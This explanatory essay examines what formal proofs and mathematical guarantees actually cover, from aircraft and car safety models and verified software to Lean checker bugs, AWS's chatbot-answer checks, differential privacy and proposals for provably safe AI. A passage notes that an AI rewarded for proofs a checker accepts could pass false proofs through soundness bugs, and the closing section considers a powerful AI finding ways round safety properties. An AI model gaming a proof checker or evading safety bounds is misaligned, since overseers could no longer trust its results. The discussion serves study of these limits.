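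In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, published a formal analysis of the advice that ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, gives pilots. They worked out from which positions and speeds each piece of advice would keep two aircraft apart, proved the result with theorem-proving software, and compared it with the advice ACAS X actually gave. They did not set out to prove that ACAS X was safe.

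As a simplified example of the calculation, suppose a near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically, and another aircraft is approaching at the same height. The system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then pulls up at a quarter of 1 g until the aircraft reaches that rate. If the aircraft are 20 seconds apart, the pilot climbs about 340 feet, so the advice is safe. If they are 8 seconds apart, the pilot climbs only about 36 feet, so the advice comes too late.

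The comparison showed that in some situations the system's advice was not safe under the proof's assumptions. Jeannin and colleagues reported these cases to help improve ACAS X, which was still in development. Their proof also had conditions, including that the pilot follows the advice and that the other aircraft doesn't change course unexpectedly. The guarantee would not cover a pilot who climbed too slowly.

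The two groups most likely used different language because they needed different things from their proofs. Jeannin and colleagues had no product to sell, and finding unsafe advice made their work more useful. Mobileye needed carmakers and regulators to accept a product category that barely existed, which would have made it harder to list the situations in which RSS fails on a fact sheet. Aviation also has an authority that can require particular equipment and train pilots to respond in a standard way, so the assumptions are more realistic there than on the road, where nobody can require every driver to brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared.

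### A proposal for provably safe cars

RSS has also become an example in the debate about provably safe AI. A 2024 online proposal combined it with several other safeguards. The car's software would run on an operating-system kernel proven free of certain bugs, and engineers would measure how often the car's sensors fail. A neural network could drive the car, but a small, verified program would block any command that broke the RSS rules.

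The proposal originally said that if everyone else obeyed the rules, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic replied that this was plainly false, because a car can also misjudge a slippery road or misread the layout of a junction, and pedestrians don't follow RSS. The proposal's author changed "have" to "cause", added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts and lightning strikes, and changed the title to make clear that the safety depended on assumptions. The corrected claim is much closer to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved.

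Other objections concerned the idea itself. One commenter asked who causes a crash on ice that the city should have cleared. Another argued that no one can prove safety in an open world, since a car will eventually meet something unlike its training data, and nobody can guarantee that it will notice. The author accepted this in general but claimed only that a car can be proved to drive responsibly, much as people call a driver safe even though someone else might crash into them. That is a reasonable standard for blame, but it is less reassuring to a passenger, who cares about being hurt whoever is responsible.

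A third critic expected the blocking program either to stop the car from driving normally or to let through actions that nobody had proved safe. The author thought this was the most difficult part of the plan but possible, because checking a rule such as the following distance is easy. A verified program could indeed do the arithmetic many times a second, but it needs to know how far away the next car is and how fast it is moving. In a car like Mobileye's, that information comes largely from neural networks that process camera images. If the networks miss a car, the verified program will not stop the vehicle from hitting it.

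## Verified software and AI products sold as mathematically checked

The car in that proposal would run on a formally verified operating-system kernel, and such a kernel already exists. Formal verification has worked best in ordinary software, because programmers can write down exactly what a kernel or compiler should do, which nobody can do for traffic. Companies now use the same language of proof to sell AI products, including an Amazon tool that checks chatbots' answers.

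### seL4 and CompCert

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the memory. In 2009 its developers finished a computer-checked proof that its C code always behaves as a written specification requires. The abstract of their paper, *seL4*, gives the conditions in one sentence: the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the boot code must all be correct. If they are, the kernel has no buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), memory leaks or several other common errors.

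seL4's guarantee got stronger between the theorem and the product, whereas many others get weaker. The developers extended the proof from the C code to the machine code that runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. They also proved that the specification implies certain security properties, according to seL4's website. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where faults could remain, such as cache handling, handwritten assembly and boot code, which people have reviewed by hand.

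June Andronick warns users on a slide in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that "verified" does not imply "0 bugs". A system built on seL4 isn't automatically secure either, because its designers can still give an untrusted program access to secret data.

CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine code. Its developers proved that the machine code behaves as the source code specifies. This matters because a faulty compiler can put a bug into a correct program. The original proof did not cover some of the first steps, in which the compiler reads the source text.

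### The helicopter test

The US military research agency DARPA tested this kind of software against real attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which Britain's research agency ARIA cites as a precedent for provably safe AI. Kathleen Fisher, a former manager of the programme, told Big Think that programmers verify a thin base of code and run ordinary software on top of it. They then only have to prove that the ordinary software can't disrupt the overall system, whatever it does.

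Engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, using seL4 to keep the parts separate. A red team of hackers had six weeks with the helicopter and more access to its network than a real attacker could expect, but failed to break its defences, according to WIRED's *Computer Scientists Close In on Perfect, Hack-Proof Code*.

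*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 flight in which rogue camera software and an infected USB stick attacked the helicopter. The attack compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation. DARPA has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. A DARPA manager told Air Force Magazine that the agency also invited hackers at the DEF CON security convention to take over the quadcopter, and that none succeeded.

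Press descriptions claimed more than had been proved. The Washington Times (2014) announced "a hack-proof drone", but in the same article Fisher made the much narrower claim that the software was "mathematically proven to be invulnerable to large classes of attack". Galois, a contractor on the programme, repeated WIRED's "Hack-Proof Code" headline on its own website.

Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led one of the teams, said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). His claim was almost as broad as the headlines, but the proofs covered only particular properties of particular components, so they could not show this for a whole aircraft. The helicopter stayed safe in 2017 because its designers had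 expected attackers to get into some subsystems and had isolated them.

### Where testers found bugs

Two studies give a better idea of what verification achieves, because they looked for bugs systematically. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues described Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs that have only one correct output. Testers compile each program with several compilers and run the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

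"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, many of them in widely used compilers. Some were in CompCert, a formally verified compiler, but in parts that the proof did not cover. About six years of computing time turned up no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation steps, where every other compiler tested had bugs.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which run on several computers and have to stay consistent when messages get lost. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports 16 bugs, mostly at the boundary between verified and unverified code. For example, a proof might assume that each message arrives only once. If the unverified network code lets a duplicate through, the verified code can carry out the same instruction twice.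 The researchers found no bugs in the protocols themselves, which are the hardest part to get right and which the proofs covered.

These are strong results for verification, since the code that the proofs covered had almost no bugs. They give less support to the label "verified", because somebody who buys a "verified" database runs the whole program, and the code around a correct protocol can still lose their data. Fonseca and colleagues chose the three systems themselves, and all were research prototypes, so other verified software may do better or worse.

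### Programs that AI wrote and proved

Proofs of this kind used to take experts years, but AI can now do much of the work. By April 2026 ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression software zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems covers all data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This theorem is weaker than it looks. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without compressing anything. It also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's own compressor didn't produce, such as one made by an attacker. Other lean-zip proofs cover the compression format itself.

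*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a programmer had Anthropic's Claude attack lean-zip over a weekend. The programmer first deleted the theorems to hide the fact that the code was verified. Claude set up 16 testing programs that fed lean-zip malformed input about 105 million times. The tests found no memory faults in the verified code but two bugs outside it.

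One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. When given a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes, the program requested more memory than the computer had and crashed.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. A 64-bit number can go only up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 before it starts again at zero, so when n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum came out as 23, and the runtime reserved 23 bytes for a program that was about to write far more. The bug was in every version of Lean at the time, and lean-zip's proofs assumed that the runtime was correct.

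Verification has also worked for generating the random noise in differential privacy, a step that Mironov showed in 2012 to be broken in ordinary code. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), more than 12,000 lines of Lean prove the noise generators in SampCert correct, and Amazon uses them in a product. Lean also discloses in the presentation that users have to trust the custom tool that turns the Lean code into the deployed program.

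All of these proofs depend on Lean accepting only valid ones. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's chief architect, Leo de Moura, described proofs that a machine checks "with no room for error". Five months later, users found two soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, the part that checks every proof. Either bug would have let a malicious program get any false statement accepted as a theorem.

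Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of an OpenAI model, and Lean released a fix on 22 July 2026. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited the second bug. The Lean team pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report, according to the team's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

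The second bug was more serious because it also got past Lean's recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one. Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both bugs, according to Lean's report.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), published in September by the security company Trail of Bits, exploits a mismatch between Lean's mathematical definitions and its compiled code. If a program asks for one byte of text at an extremely distant position, Lean's definition gives an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

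This time the proof relied on an optional feature that trusts the compiled code, rather than on a fault in the kernel. A standard command lists that trust as an extra assumption, but someone who saw only the tick marks on the screen would have missed it.

Bugs like these are unlikely to affect a proof written in good faith. They matter more when developers reward an AI for writing proofs that the checker accepts, because a false proof that passes earns the same reward as a valid one. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* objects more generally to the assumption that formal code is always good code. It cites a claim from a Lean discussion forum that "hallucination-free program synthesis" is achievable.

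### How Amazon checks a chatbot's answer

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a product for checking a chatbot's answers against a company's own rules. It is called Automated Reasoning checks, and AWS released it in August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

1. A language model reads a policy document, such as a staff handbook, and turns it into variables and logical rules. The customer can inspect, test and correct them.
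2. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the same variables. By default, all three translations have to agree.
3. A solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of logical statements, compares the translation with the rules. It reports "valid" if the answer follows from them, "invalid" if they contradict it, and "satisfiable" if the answer could be true or false.

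In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, a chatbot tells a part-time employee with 8 months of service that they qualify for parental leave. Part-time employees don't qualify, so the answer is wrong. But the only relevant rule in the system is

months of service > 6 ⇒ eligible

The language models correctly translate the conversation into 8 months of service, part-time status, and the claim "eligible". The solver searches for a case in which the rule holds and the claim is false. None exists, because 8 is more than 6, so the solver returns "valid". It has proved that the answer follows from the rules it was given, but those rules left out the exclusion of part-time staff.

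Changing the rule to "full-time and more than 6 months ⇒ eligible" would not fully fix this. The new rule doesn't apply to part-time employees, so their eligibility could be true or false, and the result would be "satisfiable". The solver can report "invalid" only after someone adds a rule that part-time employees are not eligible.

The system can also mistranslate the conversation. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that if a customer describes a variable too vaguely, the system may not convert "2 years" into 24 months. Requiring three models to agree catches some mistakes, but all three can make the same one. *Draft-and-Prune*, by Ni, Liang and colleagues, calls such translation systems "brittle" because their output can run without errors and still have the wrong meaning.

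The solver also ignores anything the variables don't capture. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The result could be "valid" if no variable records whether a note is genuine.

The verdict is therefore guaranteed to be right as long as the rules match the document and the translation is right. AWS says clearly in its documentation that the translation step "may contain errors" and that only the solver's step is mathematically sound.

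### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS was much less careful in its announcements. The first, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. At the full launch, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" and "provable assurance". A product that proved answers correct would not need an accuracy figure. The trade site Cloud Wars then repeated the figure without the words "up to".

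AWS still cited the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026), alongside the phrase "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing". A week later, AWS acknowledged in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

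The announcements don't explain how AWS measured the 99%. The closest published figure is the 99.4% "soundness" in the paper by An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS. The word does not have its usual logical sense here. It means the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

The researchers tested 563 answers three times each, which gave 1,131 decisions on correct answers and 558 on answers that the system should not have approved. The table compares some of the methods they tested. The last row is a hypothetical checker that rejects everything:

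| Method | Bad answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| Same, with a single translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three language models voting, no logic | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| One language model with extended thinking | 49 | 622 | 97.1% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based method | 1 | 75 | 99.9% |
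| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Amazon's system recognised only 15% of the correct answers, so "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" describes this result poorly. Across all its decisions, the system was right 42.4% of the time, which is what accuracy usually means. About one in 18 of its "valid" results was wrong.

The system is still useful for some purposes. It approved a third as many bad answers as the three language models without logic, and a company that gives loan advice may accept more false alarms in return. An and colleagues report the low recognition rate openly and argue that a rejected answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff. In a test on real company policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers approved from 9% to 46%.

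The one-in-18 figure also depends on the share of a chatbot's answers that are correct. If 95% were correct and the error rates stayed the same, only about one "valid" verdict in 160 would be wrong.

Checking the rules by hand also helps. No one had corrected the rules used for the 1,689 decisions. In a separate test on an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. But the test had only 18 bad answers, and a system that wrongly approves 15% of bad answers would still approve none of the 18 about one time in 20. About two-thirds of the test questions were also available to the people correcting the rules.

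AWS has not published the data from its main test, so outsiders can't repeat it, and there appears to be no independent test of the product. An and colleagues made most of the bad answers by mechanically altering correct ones, for example by removing a condition, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may make other kinds of mistakes. Experts quoted in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations* doubted that the preview version would prevent every hallucination, but they offered no test results. For now, customers who want to know the error rate for their own policy have to write test questions and measure it themselves.

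## What the public understood and what regulators asked for

AWS explains the limits of its proofs in technical documentation, but most people see only phrases like "provable assurance". Differential privacy seems to be the only case where researchers have tested how the public understands such phrases. They found that ordinary descriptions of it led people to expect protections that many systems don't provide.

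### What people expect from differential privacy

For *I need a better description* (2021), Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles collected 76 public descriptions of differential privacy: 36 from companies and agencies, 30 from the media and 10 from academic work. Most did not indicate whether the system was local, like Apple's, or central. The difference matters to the people whose data is collected, because a hacker who breaks into a central system can read their actual records.

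The researchers condensed the 76 descriptions into six short ones. One stated that people "incur almost no risk by joining the dataset", and another described the method only as the gold standard. They surveyed 1,208 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each respondent imagined being asked to share either their salary with a pay-transparency group or their medical records with a research non-profit. Most also read one of the six descriptions, while a control group read nothing about privacy protection. All respondents then judged whether various leaks could happen.

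In a separate survey of 1,216 people, the researchers had asked which of these leaks respondents would want to understand better before sharing anything. The table combines the two surveys:

| Who might learn the person's data | Wanted to know more | Descriptions that raised confidence (of 6) | Does simple central DP prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another organisation that receives the data | 60.3% | 3 | No |
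| The organisation collecting the data | 55.3% | 0 | No |
| A hacker | 52.1% | 4 | No |
| An analyst at the organisation | 43.5% | 5 | No |
| Anyone who sees the published charts | 40.8% | 5 | Yes |
| Police with a court order | 39.8% | 1 | No |

Local differential privacy protects against all six leaks. Differential privacy in a simple central system protects only against leaks through the published charts, which fewer people asked about than almost any other kind.

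The descriptions raised confidence in 18 of the 36 combinations. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about two. In 13 of the 18, the extra confidence would be misplaced if the system were central. The "almost no risk" description had the broadest effect. People who read it had 2.6 times the control group's odds of believing that a hacker could not get their data.

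Too much trust was not the only problem, however. Respondents were right about roughly half of the leaks for central systems and fewer than half for local ones, counting "I don't know" as wrong. Users of a well-designed local system may therefore underestimate its protection.

None of the six descriptions made people measurably more willing to share their data, though for some descriptions the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a doubling of the odds. An earlier study by Aiping Xiong and colleagues found an increase, but it excluded people who twice failed to show that they understood the explanation. Cummings and colleagues suspect that respondents often read about a different protection from the one they cared about. In the first survey, among people who worried about hackers, the odds of sharing were about three times as high for those told there was no such risk as for those told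 the risk was high.

There is good evidence that common descriptions create false beliefs, but no good evidence that those beliefs lead people to hand over data. Both surveys used hypothetical requests, and Mechanical Turk workers poorly represent older and less educated Americans.

### Explaining epsilon

The descriptions in that study also left out epsilon. In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could use epsilon if it was translated into odds. They recruited 963 Americans through Prolific, a site for online studies.

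Respondents imagined that their employer was asking a team whether it felt supported by its manager. They wanted to answer no. The manager might retaliate, and already knew that everyone else would answer yes. The company would send the manager the number of "no" answers with Laplace noise added. The true number is 1 if the respondent answers honestly and 0 if not, so the manager's best guess is that the respondent said no whenever the reported figure is above 0.5. That guess is wrong with probability

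½ × e^(−ε/2)

which is 39% at ε = 0.5 and 7% at ε = 4.

One group read these odds as text. At ε = 0.5, they read that 39 of 100 possible reports would make the manager believe they had said no if they stayed out of the survey, and 61 of 100 if they took part. A second group also saw the odds as rows of icons. A third group saw five sample reports for each choice instead of the odds. One control group read about a survey with no privacy protection, and another read about a protection described without epsilon.

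Explaining the risk as odds worked much better than showing people sample reports. On two questions about the risk, the odds of a higher score were 4.7 times as great for people who read the explanation as text, and 7.6 times as great for those who saw it as icons, as for people who saw the sample reports. People who saw the sample reports also did worse than those who had no protection to think about.

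People understood the sample reports least, but those reports persuaded the most people to share their data. They raised the odds of sharing almost fourfold compared with the description that omitted epsilon, while the two clearer explanations roughly doubled the odds. A company that cared more about collecting data than about informed consent would therefore have reason to use the sample reports.

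Each increase of 1 in epsilon also lowered people's odds of sharing by about 19%, so raising it from 0.5 to 4 would roughly halve them. This undercuts the excuse that epsilon is too technical to publish, at least when a company can translate it into a concrete risk.

Even the best explanation understated the worst case. At ε = 4, "93 of 100 reports" describes how often the manager would guess right about an honest respondent, but not how sure the manager would be. Half of the reports on an honest respondent would show a figure of 1 or more, and a manager who started out 50% sure would be about 98% sure after seeing any such figure. Nanayakkara and colleagues also tested only one scenario with a single published number. The epsilon of a phone that reports every day would be harder to explain.

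### What experts want on a label

Between May and August 2024, Dibia and colleagues interviewed 12 experts from 10 organisations about what companies should have to disclose in a standard label modelled on food nutrition labels. Most of the experts had helped to build government or commercial systems.

The experts agreed that a label should give epsilon, delta and the privacy unit. Eight stressed the unit, and seven said people often overlook it. "The privacy guarantee is meaningless if you don't have that," one said. Another expected a label to expose companies that claim to protect users but protect devices instead, counting somebody with a phone and a tablet as two people.

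Only three experts discussed telling the public whether a system is local or central, but all three considered it very important. The confusion among respondents in Cummings and colleagues' study suggests that the experts were right.

Experts agreed less on acceptable values of epsilon. Five thought it should ideally be no higher than 4. One called anything above 10 "basically no privacy", while another would accept up to 20 for complex data. At 20, an attacker's odds can grow by a factor of nearly 500 million. Readers could therefore see a label with every number correct and still not know whether the protection was good.

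One expert proposed setting delta to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the data, and the paper includes this in its summary of expert guidance. This would permit very weak guarantees. For a hospital with 200,000 patients, delta would be about 0.0022, and a procedure that published the full records of 447 randomly chosen patients would satisfy differential privacy. Another expert's formula, 1/(n × log n), is far stricter and would rule out that procedure.

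All the experts liked a label with a short summary for the public and a second layer of technical detail, although the researchers had proposed that design themselves. Nobody has yet tested it on readers. The experts' main point of agreement about the public was that nobody knows how best to explain these guarantees to them.

There seem to be no comparable studies of "certified" or "formally verified" AI. Cullen and colleagues' warning that certificates will make companies complacent therefore remains untested, as does any claim that buyers understand these terms. Researchers could easily adapt the existing designs, for example by showing buyers an image classifier described as "certified robust" and asking whether the certificate means that its answers are correct or that a sticker on a stop sign won't change its answer.

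### NIST's guidelines

The most detailed official advice on evaluating a mathematical privacy claim comes from NIST. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the agency to write guidelines on differential privacy. Near and Darais completed a draft that December, and NIST published the final version, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025, after President Trump had revoked the order. Fifteen months after publication, NIST's parent department, the Department of Commerce, banned noise in new census products.

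NIST (2025) wrote that its guidelines would help readers evaluate the promises "made (and not made)" when an organisation uses differential privacy. It gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that re-identification is impossible, a promise that differential privacy does not make at any useful epsilon.

The draft itself came close to making the vendor's promise. Near and Darais argued that an attacker can't re-identify a person whose data are missing, so under differential privacy the attack "will not be successful even if X does contribute data". But differential privacy only limits how much X's data can change the chance that an attacker names X. A guess that would be wrong without X's record may be correct with it. The draft explained elsewhere that large epsilons may not give meaningful privacy. NIST scientist Gary Howarth said that the final version used more precise language, though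 he did not mention this passage.

The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, in which each part depends on those below it. Epsilon is at the top, with the privacy unit underneath. The algorithms come next, along with whether the code implements them correctly. The lower levels cover who can query the data, which parties are trusted, how the organisation secures the raw records and what it collects.

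Near and Darais also describe several "privacy hazards". One arises when an organisation converts ρ, the Census Bureau's measure of privacy loss, to epsilon, because the result depends on the delta it chooses. The same guarantee, ρ = 0.1, can appear as ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01 or as ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A vendor could therefore advertise a much smaller epsilon without adding any noise. Near and Darais advise organisations to publish ρ so that others can convert it using their own delta.

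Another hazard is publishing exact figures from the same data. Suppose the hospital releases its diabetes count with noise but also gives a newspaper the exact number of diabetic patients in each ward. The noisy count still has its guarantee, but anyone can add up the ward figures to get the exact total. A buyer who sees "differentially private" on one table could easily assume the label covers everything the hospital publishes.

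The third concerns custom code. NIST strongly recommends well-tested libraries because programmers can easily break a guarantee when they write the algorithms themselves. This is good advice, but the audit by Cebere and colleagues showed that using a library doesn't ensure the guarantee holds.

NIST does not currently certify anything under these guidelines, so a vendor can say it "follows NIST guidelines" without having passed any test. Nor do they require anyone to publish a proof. Near and Darais hoped that the guidelines would lead to a standard, and that certification would one day let non-experts recognise a sound system without understanding epsilon.

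### Whether differentially private data are anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives companies a strong reason to care about the label, because it imposes duties on anyone who handles personal data but does not apply to anonymous data. If regulators accepted the output of a differentially private system as anonymous, a company could publish or sell it much more freely.

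In a joint opinion in 2014, the EU's data protection authorities assessed anonymisation methods by asking whether someone could still single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something about that person. They thought differential privacy might remove all three risks. But they said the results remained personal data as long as the organisation kept the original records, because it could use those records to identify people. On that view, the hospital's published count would be personal data for the hospital itself, however small the epsilon.

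The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings these authorities together, adopted a draft replacement, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), on 7 July 2026. The draft treats data as anonymous if they do not relate to an identified or identifiable person. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), whether data meet this test now depends on who holds them and what that holder can realistically do with them. The hospital's count could therefore be anonymous to a newspaper reader even if it is not anonymous to the hospital.

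The draft also adds a test for re-identification by inference, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026). It is hard to predict how regulators would apply this test to differential privacy, which permits any inference that would work equally well without the person's record.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation do not require a proof, and a proof would not settle whether data are anonymous. The commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* notes that the EDPB does not say when to use differential privacy and offers no ready-made way to show that data are anonymous. Organisations often have to assess each case separately. They could presumably submit an epsilon value as evidence, but there is no official threshold to meet. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines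 on anonymisation* (2026).

Legal anonymity can also depend on contractual promises instead of mathematics. Under EU competition rules, Google's parent company Alphabet must share search data with rival search engines, including what users clicked on. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepted anonymisation that relies partly on contracts with the recipients, although it called the click data highly unique. Talus (2026), the board's chair, cautioned in a letter to the European Commission that the same measures might not be enough in other circumstances.

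The bound in differential privacy, unlike legal anonymity, doesn't depend on who receives the output, what else they know, or whether anyone keeps a contract. Data can therefore be legally anonymous without any differential privacy guarantee, and data with a correct proof at ε = 20 might still count as personal.

Britain's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is more welcoming, and in its 2023 guidance on privacy technologies it accepts that both local and central differential privacy can make information anonymous if the organisation adds enough noise. It doesn't set a value for epsilon, however, so a proof of differential privacy can support a claim of anonymity but isn't enough to establish it. Any original records that the organisation keeps are still personal information.

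The advertising trade body IAB Europe has asked regulators to treat such technologies as a mitigating factor when setting GDPR fines, according to *Less permission, more math* (Rijo, 2026). If regulators agreed, the label could directly reduce a company's fine. Regulators would then have to decide whether a system with an epsilon of 14 deserves the same credit as one with an epsilon of 1, which neither European nor British guidance settles.

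### Aviation rules and the EU AI Act

Of the rules compared here, those for aviation give proofs the clearest role. A 2011 supplement to the industry's main software standard lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs. They must show that their method is sound and justify every assumption it relies on. A developer who didn't disclose an unmet assumption would therefore fail to comply, even if the theorem was correct.

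That supplement covers conventional software. For machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance in 2024 that asks developers to show that a trained model is stable and robust in the conditions where it will operate. Developers can use formal methods to show this, but EASA doesn't require them. EASA had already studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace, using a neural network that estimates how long an aircraft part will last.

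EASA's caution makes sense because verifiers can handle only small networks. If EASA required a proof for every model, it would rule out most image-recognition systems, and developers might choose properties that are easy to prove over those that matter for safety.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, policing and medical devices, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article does not mention proofs or robustness certificates, so a provider could try to comply with testing alone.

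The Act leaves the details to technical standards, which the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write. A company that follows a standard officially adopted for the Act is legally presumed to comply. An existing international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks but does not oblige anyone to do so. IEEE 2846, the standard for self-driving cars, likewise lists the assumptions developers must consider in a safety model without requiring a proof.

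The AI Act also uses "certificate" in a different sense from research on certified robustness. For some high-risk systems, an independent body assesses the product or its maker's quality controls and issues a certificate of conformity. That certificate may not cover how far an attacker can alter an input. A vendor with one could truthfully advertise its AI system as "certified", and a buyer who had read about certified robustness might think the system's robustness had been mathematically proven.

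### Advertising law and enforcement

US consumer-protection law requires companies to have evidence for what they advertise, though it does not require them to prove their products mathematically. Under a 1984 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If an advertisement cites a particular kind of support, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that support. By the same logic, a vendor that advertises "mathematically proven" privacy should have a proof that covers the product it sells.

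A proof would not always be enough, because the FTC considers the overall impression that an advertisement makes on reasonable consumers, and a literally true statement can still mislead them. For example, suppose a company with a central system advertised differential privacy and customers took this to mean that hackers could not read their data. That impression would be false even if the company reported epsilon correctly. Surveys like those of Cummings and colleagues could help show what customers had understood.

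There is no well-known case of a regulator punishing a company because a formal guarantee was false or overstated. The closest is probably the FTC's action against the video-call company Zoom, which settled in 2020. Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption, which means that only the participants in a call can decrypt it, but the FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. "End-to-end encryption" has a precise technical meaning, although it is not a theorem about a product. Zoom agreed to improve its security but paid no fine.

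More recently, Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over "anonymised" data that were not anonymous, according to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026). There is no sign that IQVIA had claimed differential privacy or any other formal guarantee.

False formal guarantees may also be harder to detect. In Zoom's case, the main question was who held the keys. Tramèr and colleagues had to train many thousands of models to disprove an epsilon of 0.21, even though they had the source code. A company that publishes no epsilon gives outsiders no number to test, though the FTC could still ask what evidence it had before it advertised.

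## Proposals for provably safe advanced AI

Regulators accept proofs as evidence but rarely require them. Some AI researchers want governments to ban the most capable AI systems unless developers can give a mathematical bound on the harm those systems might do. Such a bound would require a precise description of harm and of the part of the world the AI can affect.

### The "only path" argument

The boldest proposal is *Provably safe systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Tegmark and Omohundro doubt that training such a system to behave well is enough, because a hostile person or another AI would search for any remaining weakness. They favor proof because it holds however clever the attacker is.

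Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. AI systems would discover useful methods, turn them into ordinary code and prove the code correct. The finished product would generally not be a neural network, because networks are too messy to verify. Humans would control the specification, and AI would not write the proof checker.

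Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, computer chips and other equipment would work only when given a proof of safety. Suppose terrorists use AI to design a virus, order the DNA for it and spread it with drones. The design software, the processors it runs on, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each require a proof, so the plot could fail at any of these points. Governments would impose the rule on every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, except that the hardware itself would enforce the rule.

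In his December talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) said that by "provable" he meant "the harm being impossible according to the laws of physics". He also suggested a law against AGI without "provable safety bounds", or at the very least against AGI without quantitative ones. The second version is much weaker, since developers can estimate a quantitative bound from tests. The comparison with medicine fits the weaker version better, because drug regulators rely on statistics from trials rather than proof that a drug is safe.

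The claim that only provable safety would work rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro add that a computer has only finitely many states. If a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way.

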